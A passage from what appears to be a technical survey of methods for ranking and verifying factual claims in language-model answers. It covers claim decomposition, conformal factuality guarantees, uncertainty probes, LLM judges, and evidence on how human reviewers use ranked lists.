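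Facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often, partly because models carry earlier errors forward. A reviewer with no scores could reasonably start at the end.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clarify vague references and remove irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number", while its relevance filter removed some checkable claims. The paper's own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. Annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

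*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which adds a test for ambiguity. For example, a sentence might credit AI with progress in clean power and farming at two companies, without making clear whether each company made progress in both fields or only one. If the context doesn't settle it, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. That is sensible for an automatic fact-checker, but a human reviewer would want to see such sentences because nobody has checked them.

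Newer systems are mostly designed to reduce the work of checking. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is too low to judge a claim directly, and stores evidence for reuse. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the older design, with VeriScore as its main measure and GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

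### Accuracy and cost

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check one biography. Running VeriScore with OpenAI's models in 2024 cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or $2.60 each. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the same job without those fees. On one graphics card, these models took about 36 seconds to extract the claims from each answer and about 0.7 seconds to verify each claim. Niwa and colleagues paid annotators $2.50 per judgement, which would come to about $28 for an average answer.

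The model that judges the claims can be small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared a 184-million-parameter entailment model with much larger language models that rated their confidence in each claim. With the reference text available to both kinds, the entailment model did as well or better. The paper reports that it used more than 100 times less computation, although the paper's own estimates for the entailment model and gpt-oss-20b differ by a factor of about 29. Larger language models weren't reliably better raters than smaller ones.

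*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VeriScore agreed with the consensus of human annotators on 84% of claims. Suppose a checker correctly judges 84% of both true and false claims, and an answer has 20 claims, two of them false. On average, it would flag 1.7 of the false claims and 2.9 of the true ones. The reviewer would miss few errors, but nearly two thirds of the flagged claims would be true. Scores also depend on the evidence source. When the study compared ways to make models more factual, switching the source changed the scores more than switching the method did.

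"Unsupported" also rarely means "false". When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, 144 were unsupported, but the results contradicted only 9 of those and left the other 135 open. In a separate sample, VeriScore automatically labelled as unsupported the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era, so the claim was neither confirmed nor refuted. VeriScore puts contradicted and open claims in one "unsupported" class, which is fine for scoring a model, but a reviewer should keep them apart.

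### From claim scores to a ranking of sentences

Suppose the checker gives each claim in a sentence a probability of being wrong, p₁ to pₘ. If the claims are independent, the chance that the sentence contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

If a sentence's score is the probability that at least one of its claims is wrong, and errors are independent, a sentence with three claims that each have a 10% chance of being wrong scores 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Long sentences therefore tend to rank higher, because they usually contain more claims. For example, a sentence with ten claims at 5% each scores 40% and ranks above a one-claim sentence at 35%.

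A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of sentences should start with the long one, because it is more likely to contain an error. If the limit is time, the reviewer should start with the short one. At three minutes per claim, the long sentence takes half an hour to check and contains 0.5 errors on average, while the short one takes three minutes and contains 0.35.

The sentence score can also hide where the risk lies. Claims at 2%, 2% and 25% give a sentence score of 28%, almost the same as three claims at 10%. In the first case, checking the 25% claim deals with most of the risk, so it makes sense to show reviewers the claim scores as well as the sentence score.

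Independence is a strong assumption. If three claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong but are always wrong together, the sentence's risk is 10%, not the 27% that independence implies. Errors seem to cluster. In ChatGPT's biographies, 58% of the facts were right. If every sentence held 4.4 independent facts with the same error rate, nearly 90% of sentences would contain both right and wrong facts, but only 40% did. Some of the gap comes from the choice of people, since ChatGPT was far more accurate about famous people than about obscure ones, and some from short sentences with only one fact. Still, a simple rule that gives each sentence the score of its worst claim, as FactSelfCheck does, may not lose much accuracy.

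Fine splitting makes the problem worse. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the formula gives the statement a 34% chance of containing an error, although the claims largely repeat each other. A sentence's rank can also change from one run to the next, because the splitting isn't stable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

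### What goes wrong when a system splits text

#### Lost context

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would reject a true statement.

They measured how often this kind of thing happens. For each claim, a language model wrote a fuller version with all the missing context, and a checker searched for evidence on both. Across the four extraction methods they tested, with Google as the search engine, 6.5% to 7.4% of claims passed in the short version but failed in the full one. Each of these is a potential missed error. Another 4.5% to 5.9% failed in the short version and passed in the full one, which leads to wasted checks. (Some full versions may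 have failed only because evidence for a long, detailed claim is harder to find.)

In a further 8% to 10% of cases, both versions of the claim passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. In the paper's example, a sentence calls a political adviser named Miller the architect of an immigration policy. The short claim "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a different Miller who designs buildings.

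These gaps are hard to spot by reading the claims. Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 extracted claims by hand and found that only 13 needed the surrounding text and only one misstated the answer. A search based on a claim that reads well can still retrieve the wrong evidence.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes adding just enough context for a claim to stand alone, because each extra detail must also be verified. *DnDScore* (2024) keeps the short claim and gives the checker its context alongside it. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so a reviewer can see which words weren't in the answer.

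#### Omitted claims

A checker can't find errors in claims that the splitter leaves out. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers into pieces of information and tested which pieces the extracted claims covered. They used GPT-4o to run all four extraction methods, including DnD, the splitter used in *DnDScore*.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content covered | Uncheckable content left out |
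|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore avoids uncheckable content so strictly that it also drops 44% of the checkable content. If that content is as error-prone as the rest, even a perfect judge would miss 44% of the errors when working from VeriScore's claims, compared with 12% when working from Claimify's. SAFE and DnD leave little out, but they give the reviewer many opinions and truisms. A simple safeguard would be to show the reviewer which parts of the answer no claim covers.

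#### Claims too small to mean anything

An answer can be split into claims at any level of detail. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but it can be split further into claims such as "California exists". Such claims are nearly always true, so they use up checks and raise the answer's measured accuracy. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* filtered out irrelevant claims, the measured accuracy of methods that write long answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of general questions.

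Metropolitansky and Larson gave up on measuring claim size because smaller claims don't consistently improve fact-checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting prompt works poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others, and adjusts how finely it splits them.

#### True parts, false whole

Suppose the bridge briefing had included the sentence "The bridge closed in 1998 because its main span was too short". A system that extracts only the closing year and the existence of a main span finds nothing wrong, since both are correct. It misses the false claim that the span's length caused the closure. Song and colleagues describe a real case, the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Checking the victory and the reputation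 separately doesn't check whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved truth could lose what the original sentence implies. The survey cites more promising work on arithmetic. One system uses a solver to check financial claims against filed accounts, and it accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

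For ordinary prose, the obvious fix is to check the original sentence as well as its parts. This adds one check per sentence, but the text being checked then at least includes the word "because".

### Conformal factuality

A reviewer can't tell from a ranking where to stop. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which sets a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. A system keeps only the claims that score above the cut-off, which is strict enough that the kept claims are all correct with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

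Finding the threshold takes n answers in which people have labelled every claim. For each answer i, let Vᵢ be the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or minus infinity if it has none. This is the lowest threshold that removes all the errors from that answer. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take number k, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If no two values are equal, the probability that a new answer keeps only true claims is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

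The proof assumes only that the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new answer's V is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the others, so it is no higher than the k-th smallest of them with probability k/(n + 1). The proof doesn't require good scores, but bad ones push the threshold up until little of the answer remains.

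Suppose a reviewer has nine labelled briefings and wants a probability of 80%, so k is 8. Each claim's score is the share of ten sampled answers that repeat it, and the eighth-lowest V is 0.7. In the bridge briefing, the filter removes S3 and S5, which score 0.6, and S7, which scores 0.5. A reviewer who checks only the removed sentences finds two errors and one true sentence, and misses the error in S9. The guarantee allows for this, since up to a fifth of briefings may keep an error. No threshold could remove S9 without removing every other sentence, because S9 and the six remaining true sentences all score 1.

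#### How much survives

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets and scored the claims by how often they recurred in five further answers. About a quarter of the biographies were fully correct initially, and raising that share to 80% meant removing about half of the claims. For general questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, as did removing a tenth of the claims for maths problems.

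Stricter targets leave much less. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method, with a target of 95%, to GPT-6 Luna, which answered questions after searching Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Share of those answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43% | 51% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 11% | 17% | 89% |

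An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, about 98% of answers met the standard, but mostly because they were blank. Among answers with any text left, the rate was below the target. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 97% of GPT-4o mini's answers were fully supported but only 11% had any content.

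Part of the reason is the small number of labelled answers. Rehman and Yeh used 30 at a time, which makes k equal to 30 at a 95% target, so the threshold is the highest score given to any false claim in the labelled set. One high-scoring false claim can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove most of what the model writes later. A 99% target would need at least 99 labelled answers. The scores were also crude because they measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, not whether the passages supported it.

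A reviewer can check the claims below the threshold instead of deleting them, but on Natural Questions that would mean checking 89% of the claims.

#### When the guarantee fails

A new model, topic or splitting prompt can easily break exchangeability and make old labels misleading. Chen, Chen and colleagues set thresholds using GPT-4's claims and applied them to claims from smaller models. The share of answers without errors could then fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled set raised the share again but left far more answers empty, and in practice nobody knows that proportion in advance.

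The guarantee is also only an average. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the actual rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits of the data. The guarantee may also hold overall but fail for one type of question. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of questions.

Other researchers have changed the method's guarantee or the way it is met. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, limits the average share of kept claims that are false. With a 5% limit, an answer that keeps 20 claims could contain one error on average, which may be acceptable for a background note but not for a published report. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) has the model generate answers that already meet the target, and finds them more useful than answers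 filtered afterwards. The gain is largest where claims depend on each other, because a plain filter can delete a premise and keep its conclusion.

### Does splitting save effort?

Splitting claims gives the reviewer or judging model more items to check, and its benefit for automatic checkers is doubtful. When *MiniCheck* (2024) split each claim into two to four atomic facts, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, smaller checkers had mixed results, and checking cost two to four times as much. Studies of numerical claims disagree. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved a standard accuracy measure by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verification worse because some sub-questions led the model away from the main point. It also found that letting the model try several times already covered the different aspects of a claim. As models improve, splitting will probably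 matter less for reaching the right verdict and more for showing the reviewer which part is wrong.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on human judges. Three annotators assessed each of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles, either by rating the whole summary or by judging every clause and averaging the results. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators was lower when they judged clauses, falling from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Some of that fall comes from averaging many judgements, which cancels out individual slips.

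Later results for single claims are consistent with this when annotators can see the evidence. In Song and colleagues' study, three people judged claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82% of the claims. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, and Huang and colleagues recruited specialists who often got claims wrong when they worked alone.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether annotators could skip some of the clauses. Judging a random half ranked the summaries in a similar order to judging all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, although the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. This is useful for finding the worst of fifty briefings, but it doesn't help much with finding the errors in one briefing, because a random half contains only half of the errors on average. They add that partial judging may miss the problems in summaries with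 very few errors, and a good model's answers today often have fewer errors than the 2023 summaries did.

The timings suggest that a better way to save effort is to keep reviewers on a source they already know. Annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, but 116 seconds for each of the first five, when they didn't yet know the source document. Automatically highlighting the relevant source passages cut the early figure to 85 seconds but didn't change accuracy or save time overall. Min and colleagues' costs also imply that checking is fast once the source is open. At their hourly rates, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds per fact, and most facts about a person are on one Wikipedia page.

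A reviewer who follows a ranking strictly may jump between documents and have to spend time getting oriented after each switch. It would probably be faster to open the source for the highest-ranked claim and check all the doubtful claims that source covers before moving on.

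## The methods compared at equal review effort

Most of the results so far can't be compared with one another, because some are F1 scores, others are correlations, and nearly every method was tested on its own collection of texts. A fair comparison would use the same items and the same review effort for every method. We assume for now that the reviewer judges every checked item correctly.

Zhang and colleagues' test of SpanUQ, the method that picked out the wrong year in the Marie Curie sentence, comes closest to comparing the methods at equal review effort. They ranked 2,000 spans with seven methods and had people check them all.

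### How SpanUQ works

SpanUQ is a probe that reads a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each word. In the main experiments, it reads three of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. It marks the spans in an answer and scores each from 0 to 1. The probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes for one run.

The probe learns from repeated answers. For each training question, Zhang and colleagues took one main answer and sampled 20 more. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sampled answer supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. The training label for a claim is its contradiction rate:

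label = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

Answers that don't mention a claim don't affect its label, so the labels for the bridge briefing would match the earlier consistency scores that counted only contradictions.

Labelling about 256,000 spans this way took roughly five million judgements. Each new model needs its own labels and probe, but after that the probe estimates the contradiction rate from a single answer, without sampling.

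For the human test, five annotators each judged a different set of 400 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers. They had to back every judgement with an outside reference. They found 18.6% of the spans wrong, or about 372 of 2,000.

### The converted figures

Zhang and colleagues report the error rate among the spans that remain after setting aside the most uncertain ones. If the reviewer checks the spans set aside, this converts to a missed-error rate:

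missed-error rate = share left unchecked × error rate there / 18.6%

With SpanUQ, the 80% of spans with the lowest scores had an error rate of 10.5%. A reviewer who checked the other 20% would therefore miss 0.8 × 10.5/18.6, or 45%, of the errors.

| Method | What gets its own score | Missed at 20% checked | Missed at 40% | Missed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | Span | 45% | 25% | 14% |
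| Simpler probe, given the correct span boundaries | Span | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Token entropy | Span | 65% | 42% | 25% |
| FActScore variant | Answer | 68% | 45% | 27% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Answer | 69% | 47% | 28% |
| Confidence that the model states | Answer | 71% | 48% | 29% |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | Answer | 72% | 49% | 30% |
| Random choice | – | 80% | 60% | 40% |

(Token entropy measures how unpredictable the words in a span were to the model.)

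At a budget of 20%, the reviewer makes 400 checks. With SpanUQ, the reviewer finds about 204 errors, and the other 196 checks turn up none. The reviewer finds about 129 errors with token entropy, 114 with SelfCheckGPT and 74 with random choice. A perfect ranking would find all 372, so even the best method here misses about 168.

### Why the table is unfair to sampling

The versions of SelfCheckGPT and FActScore in this test gave every span in an answer the same score, so they could rank answers but not the spans within an answer. They beat random choice only by picking out bad answers, which would not help a reviewer with a single briefing. For that reviewer, the missed-error rate at a 20% budget would be 80%, the same as for random checking.

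The FActScore variant also used no retrieval. The model checked its own claims from memory, so we can infer very little from the 68% about systems that search for evidence.

The human labels allow a fairer estimate of repeated sampling, because Zhang and colleagues also report how often annotators found an error at each level of the contradiction rate.

| Contradiction rate | Spans | Share that annotators judged wrong |
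|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% |

A reviewer who checked every span with a rate of at least 0.2 would check 22% of the spans and miss 24% of the errors. Checking exactly 20% of the spans would raise the share of errors missed to about 28%. Sampling therefore does much better than the probe that imitates it, provided each claim gets its own score. But for an answer with 15 claims, sampling requires 20 further answers and 300 judgements, whereas SpanUQ requires no extra calls.

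### Errors outside the comparison

An error that all 20 sampled answers repeat gets a label of 0, so SpanUQ is trained to treat it as safe. S9, the false claim about the bridge's cables, is one such error. Among the human-checked spans, about 91 errors, nearly a quarter of the total, had a contradiction rate below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states may reveal uncertainty that the sampled text doesn't show, but they don't test whether the probe catches such errors.

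The test also leaves out claims that none of the 20 sampled answers address, because these have no contradiction rate. This probably excludes many invented details, which a model may produce only once. Methods may differ in how easily they find such details, and the figures don't measure that difference.

Only one annotator judged each span, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The answers were also short, averaging 81 to 349 words across the three main question types. Current leading models make fewer errors than Qwen3-14B, and those errors may be harder to rank.

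Neither attribution to sources nor a spectrum with verdicts was among the seven methods. No published test seems to put them on this scale.

### Asking a strong model to name the errors

The simplest alternative to these methods is to ask a strong language model which sentences in the answer are wrong. This takes one call and requires no hidden states or sampled answers.

Early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long reasoning traces, averaging 16 sections each, in which people had marked the errors. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged contained errors. Models did worse on longer traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a reason to check an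 answer with a different model from the one that wrote it.

DeltaBench also shows that a model can be poor at flagging errors but still useful for ranking. With a fixed cut-off, a small model trained to score steps of reasoning flagged only 30% of the wrong sections. But its lowest-scoring section was wrong 49% of the time, and its five lowest-scoring sections included 83% of the maximum possible number of wrong sections. A reviewer with a fixed budget can start with the lowest-scoring sections and so doesn't need a cut-off.

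In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranked lists of passages, which makes the review effort explicit. In each of 713 test papers, they planted an error that undermines a central claim. GPT-5's list missed the error 81% of the time with three passages and 61% with ten. However, ten passages are a small part of a research paper.

#### Newer models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Given detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 missed 39% of the errors in astrophysics and 19% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better.

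These figures can't be compared directly with SpanUQ's 45%, though they look better. The reviews could raise any number of points, so there was no fixed budget. The errors were also planted, and some were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

With the same prompt, the three leading models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Giving a model tools helped with some kinds of error. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21% of the numerical errors when it only read the paper and 9% when it could also run code.

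Citation errors, such as reversing what a cited paper concluded, were the hardest to find. GPT-5.5 missed 82% of them in astrophysics with the detailed instructions. The study's own system, Skepthical, which opens the cited papers, missed 53%. In machine learning, the best single models did about as well as Skepthical, apparently because they already knew the literature. S9 is a citation error in a document that few models would know, so a model that doesn't open the inspection report would probably miss it. Such a model would also find nothing wrong with S3 and S7, because the dates and the subtraction agree.

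#### Finding the place without judging it

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. A model saw only one note at a time and had to flag the one with the error and clear the other. Guessing gets both right about 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

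Many models flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version. In most of these cases, the model correctly located the altered sentence in the faulty note. Such a model can identify the sentence that matters most to the diagnosis without being able to detect whether it is correct. A reviewer who followed its flags would find errors in faulty notes but waste checks on sound ones. A standard F1 score does not reveal this problem, since a model that flags every note scores 0.67 when half the notes are faulty.

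The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may judge much better.

#### Getting more from the same model

The way a reviewer asks a model to locate its errors also matters. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a 2026 study of self-correction, models that had to quote the wrong text failed to give a usable location 26.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for models that gave a step number. Numbering the sentences of a briefing before asking about them takes little effort and avoids most of these failures.

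A second model can find errors that the first one misses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that only about a third of the paragraphs flagged by at least one of three models were flagged by all three, and that human reviewers and AI systems flagged mostly different paragraphs. Pooling the flags should reduce missed errors but gives the reviewer a longer list to check.

Splitting the answer into sentences may also help. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted increasing numbers of errors into long answers and found that models acting as judges generally tracked the decline in quality less well than other techniques did. One good, inexpensive alternative was to check each sentence with an entailment model.

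### Proposing errors and then validating them

A model asked to find errors searches the text for anything that might be wrong and, at the same time, decides whether each suspicion is justified. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates these two tasks.

Their setting is a pile of model-written maths solutions, most of them wrong, that experts have no time to read in full. The system may discard at most a small share of the valid solutions, such as 5%, and should discard as many invalid ones as it can. It works as follows:

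1. A model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven parts, counting the whole.
2. For each part, the model proposes possible errors and explains why each would invalidate the solution.
3. In separate calls, the model examines one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is serious, minor or not real. It does this 16 times per error.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any of its proposed errors received.

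Judging a single named error was much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b gave invalid solutions a worse score than valid ones 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions. The corresponding figure for named errors was 90%. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) supports this finding. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of that study's questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95% of its verdicts on other answers.

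With the 5% limit, experts had to read 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than with 16 votes on the whole solution. Training the model to validate errors raised the reduction to 57%. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test solutions themselves, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones. They also ran the system with stronger models on 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

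To adapt this to a briefing, the reviewer could check the proposed errors in order of their share of "serious" votes. For ten sentences, splitting the text and proposing errors would take about 10 calls, and each proposed error would take another 16. Nobody appears to have tested this on factual prose, and the benefit may not carry over. A model can often settle a suspected mistake in a proof by reading the proof, but it would need the inspection report to settle one about the bridge's cables. This difference may also explain why the medical models found the right sentence but misjudged it. The validating step should therefore have access to the sources.

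### The likeliest error is not always the best one to check

All these rankings put the most likely error first. Park and colleagues also weigh how easily a reviewer could correct an answer and how much harm it would do, and they show that ranking by likelihood alone can give worse results.

With 144 checks, ranking by risk alone reached about 142 wrong answers and ranking by review value reached 144. But from the available evidence, the reviewer could correct only about 43 of the wrong answers reached by risk ranking, compared with 102 of those reached by review-value ranking. This left 88% of all the wrong answers uncorrected with risk ranking and 72% with review-value ranking.

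Despite this gain, the harm-weighted share of errors left unreviewed rose by about 12 percentage points, because the review-value queue ranks errors lower when they are hard to correct.

The result also depends on how Park and colleagues set up the test. They planted the errors, rated how correctable each type was, and wrote the rules for which errors counted as repairable. No human reviewers took part. When they shifted the ratings at random by up to 0.3, the review-value queue still did better in 84% of trials.

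Their measure gives no credit for deleting an error. This makes sense for a customer who needs an answer, but the editor of a briefing can often cut a false sentence without replacing it. When that is possible, the editor can fix every error they find, so if all checks take the same effort and all errors do equal harm, the editor should start with the sentence most likely to be false.

### When better scores reduce missed errors

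A more accurate score helps only if it changes which items the reviewer checks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, using knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as (Ellin Bridge, owned by, county council). Language models extracted the facts from 500 documents. By the dataset's labels, 58% of the checkable facts from Qwen3.5-27B and 69% of those from GPT-4.1 were wrong.

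The first ranking used information from the extraction, such as word probabilities. The second added a support check, in which another model judged whether the source document supported the fact. The table shows how many more errors a perfect ranking would have found than the first ranking, and how many more the second ranking found.

| Share of facts checked | Qwen: possible gain | Qwen: actual gain | GPT-4.1: possible gain | GPT-4.1: actual gain |
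|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | −1 | 13 | 9 |
| 20% | 58 | 16 | 33 | 26 |
| 30% | 167 | 48 | 95 | 81 |
| 50% | 612 | 117 | 316 | 180 |

At a 10% budget, about 99% of the checks already found errors, so there was almost nothing to gain. The gain was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 at 20%, and for both at 30%.

When the budget is smaller than the number of errors, a better ranking can at most replace each check spent on a correct span with one that finds an error. Lin and colleagues found that the room for improvement was greatest when the number of checks roughly matched the number of errors. The SpanUQ comparison at a 20% budget is very close to that point, since 18.6% of the spans were wrong. The differences between methods would look smaller at a very small or very large budget.

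Most briefings contain far fewer errors than these knowledge graphs. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts until only 20% of the facts were wrong, the gain at a 10% budget rose from −1 to 22 errors for Qwen and from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1. Assuming they kept all the correct facts, these gains lower the missed-error rate by about 2 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

The support check also gives a rough idea of how attribution would perform at a fixed budget. Ranking GPT-4.1's facts by this check alone found 1,678 errors at a 20% budget, where a perfect ranking would have found 1,688. Ranking them by GPT-4.1's stated confidence in each fact found 1,575. The check did less well on Qwen's facts, finding 1,599 errors out of a possible 1,739. It read between 600 and 700 tokens (words or parts of words) per fact, which costs little compared with paying a person to check the fact.

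#### Errors that share a cause

Lin and colleagues also tested a rule that multiplies the chance that an entity in a knowledge graph is wrong by the number of facts that use it. Many facts can share one entity, so correcting it may repair several of them at once. The rule is much like the one suggested earlier for dependency graphs, which multiplies a sentence's risk by the number of sentences that rely on it.

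On new documents with a 20% review budget, the rule left 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more of the errors uncorrected than checking facts one at a time. It counted facts as repaired by correcting an entity even when they were also wrong for another reason. When it counted only the facts that correcting the entity would fully repair, it left 1.2 to 1.8 points fewer of the errors uncorrected than checking facts one at a time.

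In the bridge briefing, correcting the opening year in S3 fixes the service period in S7 only if the closing year in S5 is right. The value of checking S3 should therefore account for the chance that S5 is correct, rather than double because S7 depends on S3.

### What each method needs and misses

The table assumes a ten-sentence answer with one claim per sentence. An asterisk marks a measured result, often from a different kind of text. Entries without an asterisk are inferred from how the method works, except the call counts, which are all calculated. The missed-error rates are for a 20% budget.

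| Method | What it needs | Model calls | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The writing model's word probabilities | 0 | Claims in unpredictable words; misses 65% of errors* | Many recurring errors* |
| SpanUQ | Hidden states and a trained probe | 0 after training | Claims likely to vary between answers; misses 45%* | Probably most recurring errors |
| Sampling, with a score for each claim | 20 sampled answers | 221 | Claims that vary between answers; misses about 28%* | Recurring errors* |
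| Spectrum with verdicts | Ten sampled answers and one known fact | 110 | Errors that accompany a wrong answer on that fact | Recurring errors and errors unrelated to that fact |
| Slicing | A dependency graph and a doubtful claim | 10 | Root and inherited errors connected to that claim | Errors in unconnected sentences |
| Editing and rewriting | A known correct value | 160 | The sentence whose correction repairs a wrong result | Errors unrelated to that value |
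| Rewording and negating | A model to judge the variants | 120 | Claims that the model judges inconsistently* | Errors that the model accepts in every wording |
| Attribution by support check | The sources | 10 | Claims that the sources don't support* | Errors copied from a source |
| Claim decomposition with search | A search engine | 11, plus ten searches | Claims that the evidence contradicts* | Claims that the splitter omits*; errors that the search results share |
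| Direct judgement | A strong model | 1 | 61% to 81% of planted errors, with no fixed budget* | Most misquoted sources that the model doesn't know or open* |
| Proposing and validating errors | A strong model | 10, plus 16 per proposed error | Serious errors in maths solutions* | Factual errors that the text alone can't settle |

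## What reviewers do with marked text

The missed-error rates in that comparison hold only if reviewers check the highest-ranked sentences first and recognise every error they come to, and people often do neither. Much of the evidence for this comes from programmers, who had ranked lists of suspicious code long before anyone marked doubtful sentences in model answers.

### Programmers and ranked lists

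Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave graduate students 30 minutes to repair each of two programs. One was a version of Tetris in which square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. The other, NanoXML, reads structured text files and wrongly reported that two matching tags didn't match. Some students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, and the others had only an ordinary debugger.

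Among 24 students, the list made no significant difference to the average time for either bug. It did help the ten strongest students on the Tetris bug, which took them about 9 minutes with the list and 14 without it. It didn't significantly help them on NanoXML, the harder task.

Few students worked down the list from the top. The students jumped more than one place in 37% of their moves and changed direction about ten times each. Many had a guess about the cause and scanned the list for statements that fitted it.

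Only one of the ten students who clicked on the faulty statement then stopped using the list. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average, because the statement didn't look wrong by itself. A false sentence in a model answer, such as "It opened in 1934", may not look wrong by itself either. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* examines three simplifications, including counting effort only up to the first faulty statement, and finds that 55% of the experiments in the papers it surveyed make at least one of them.

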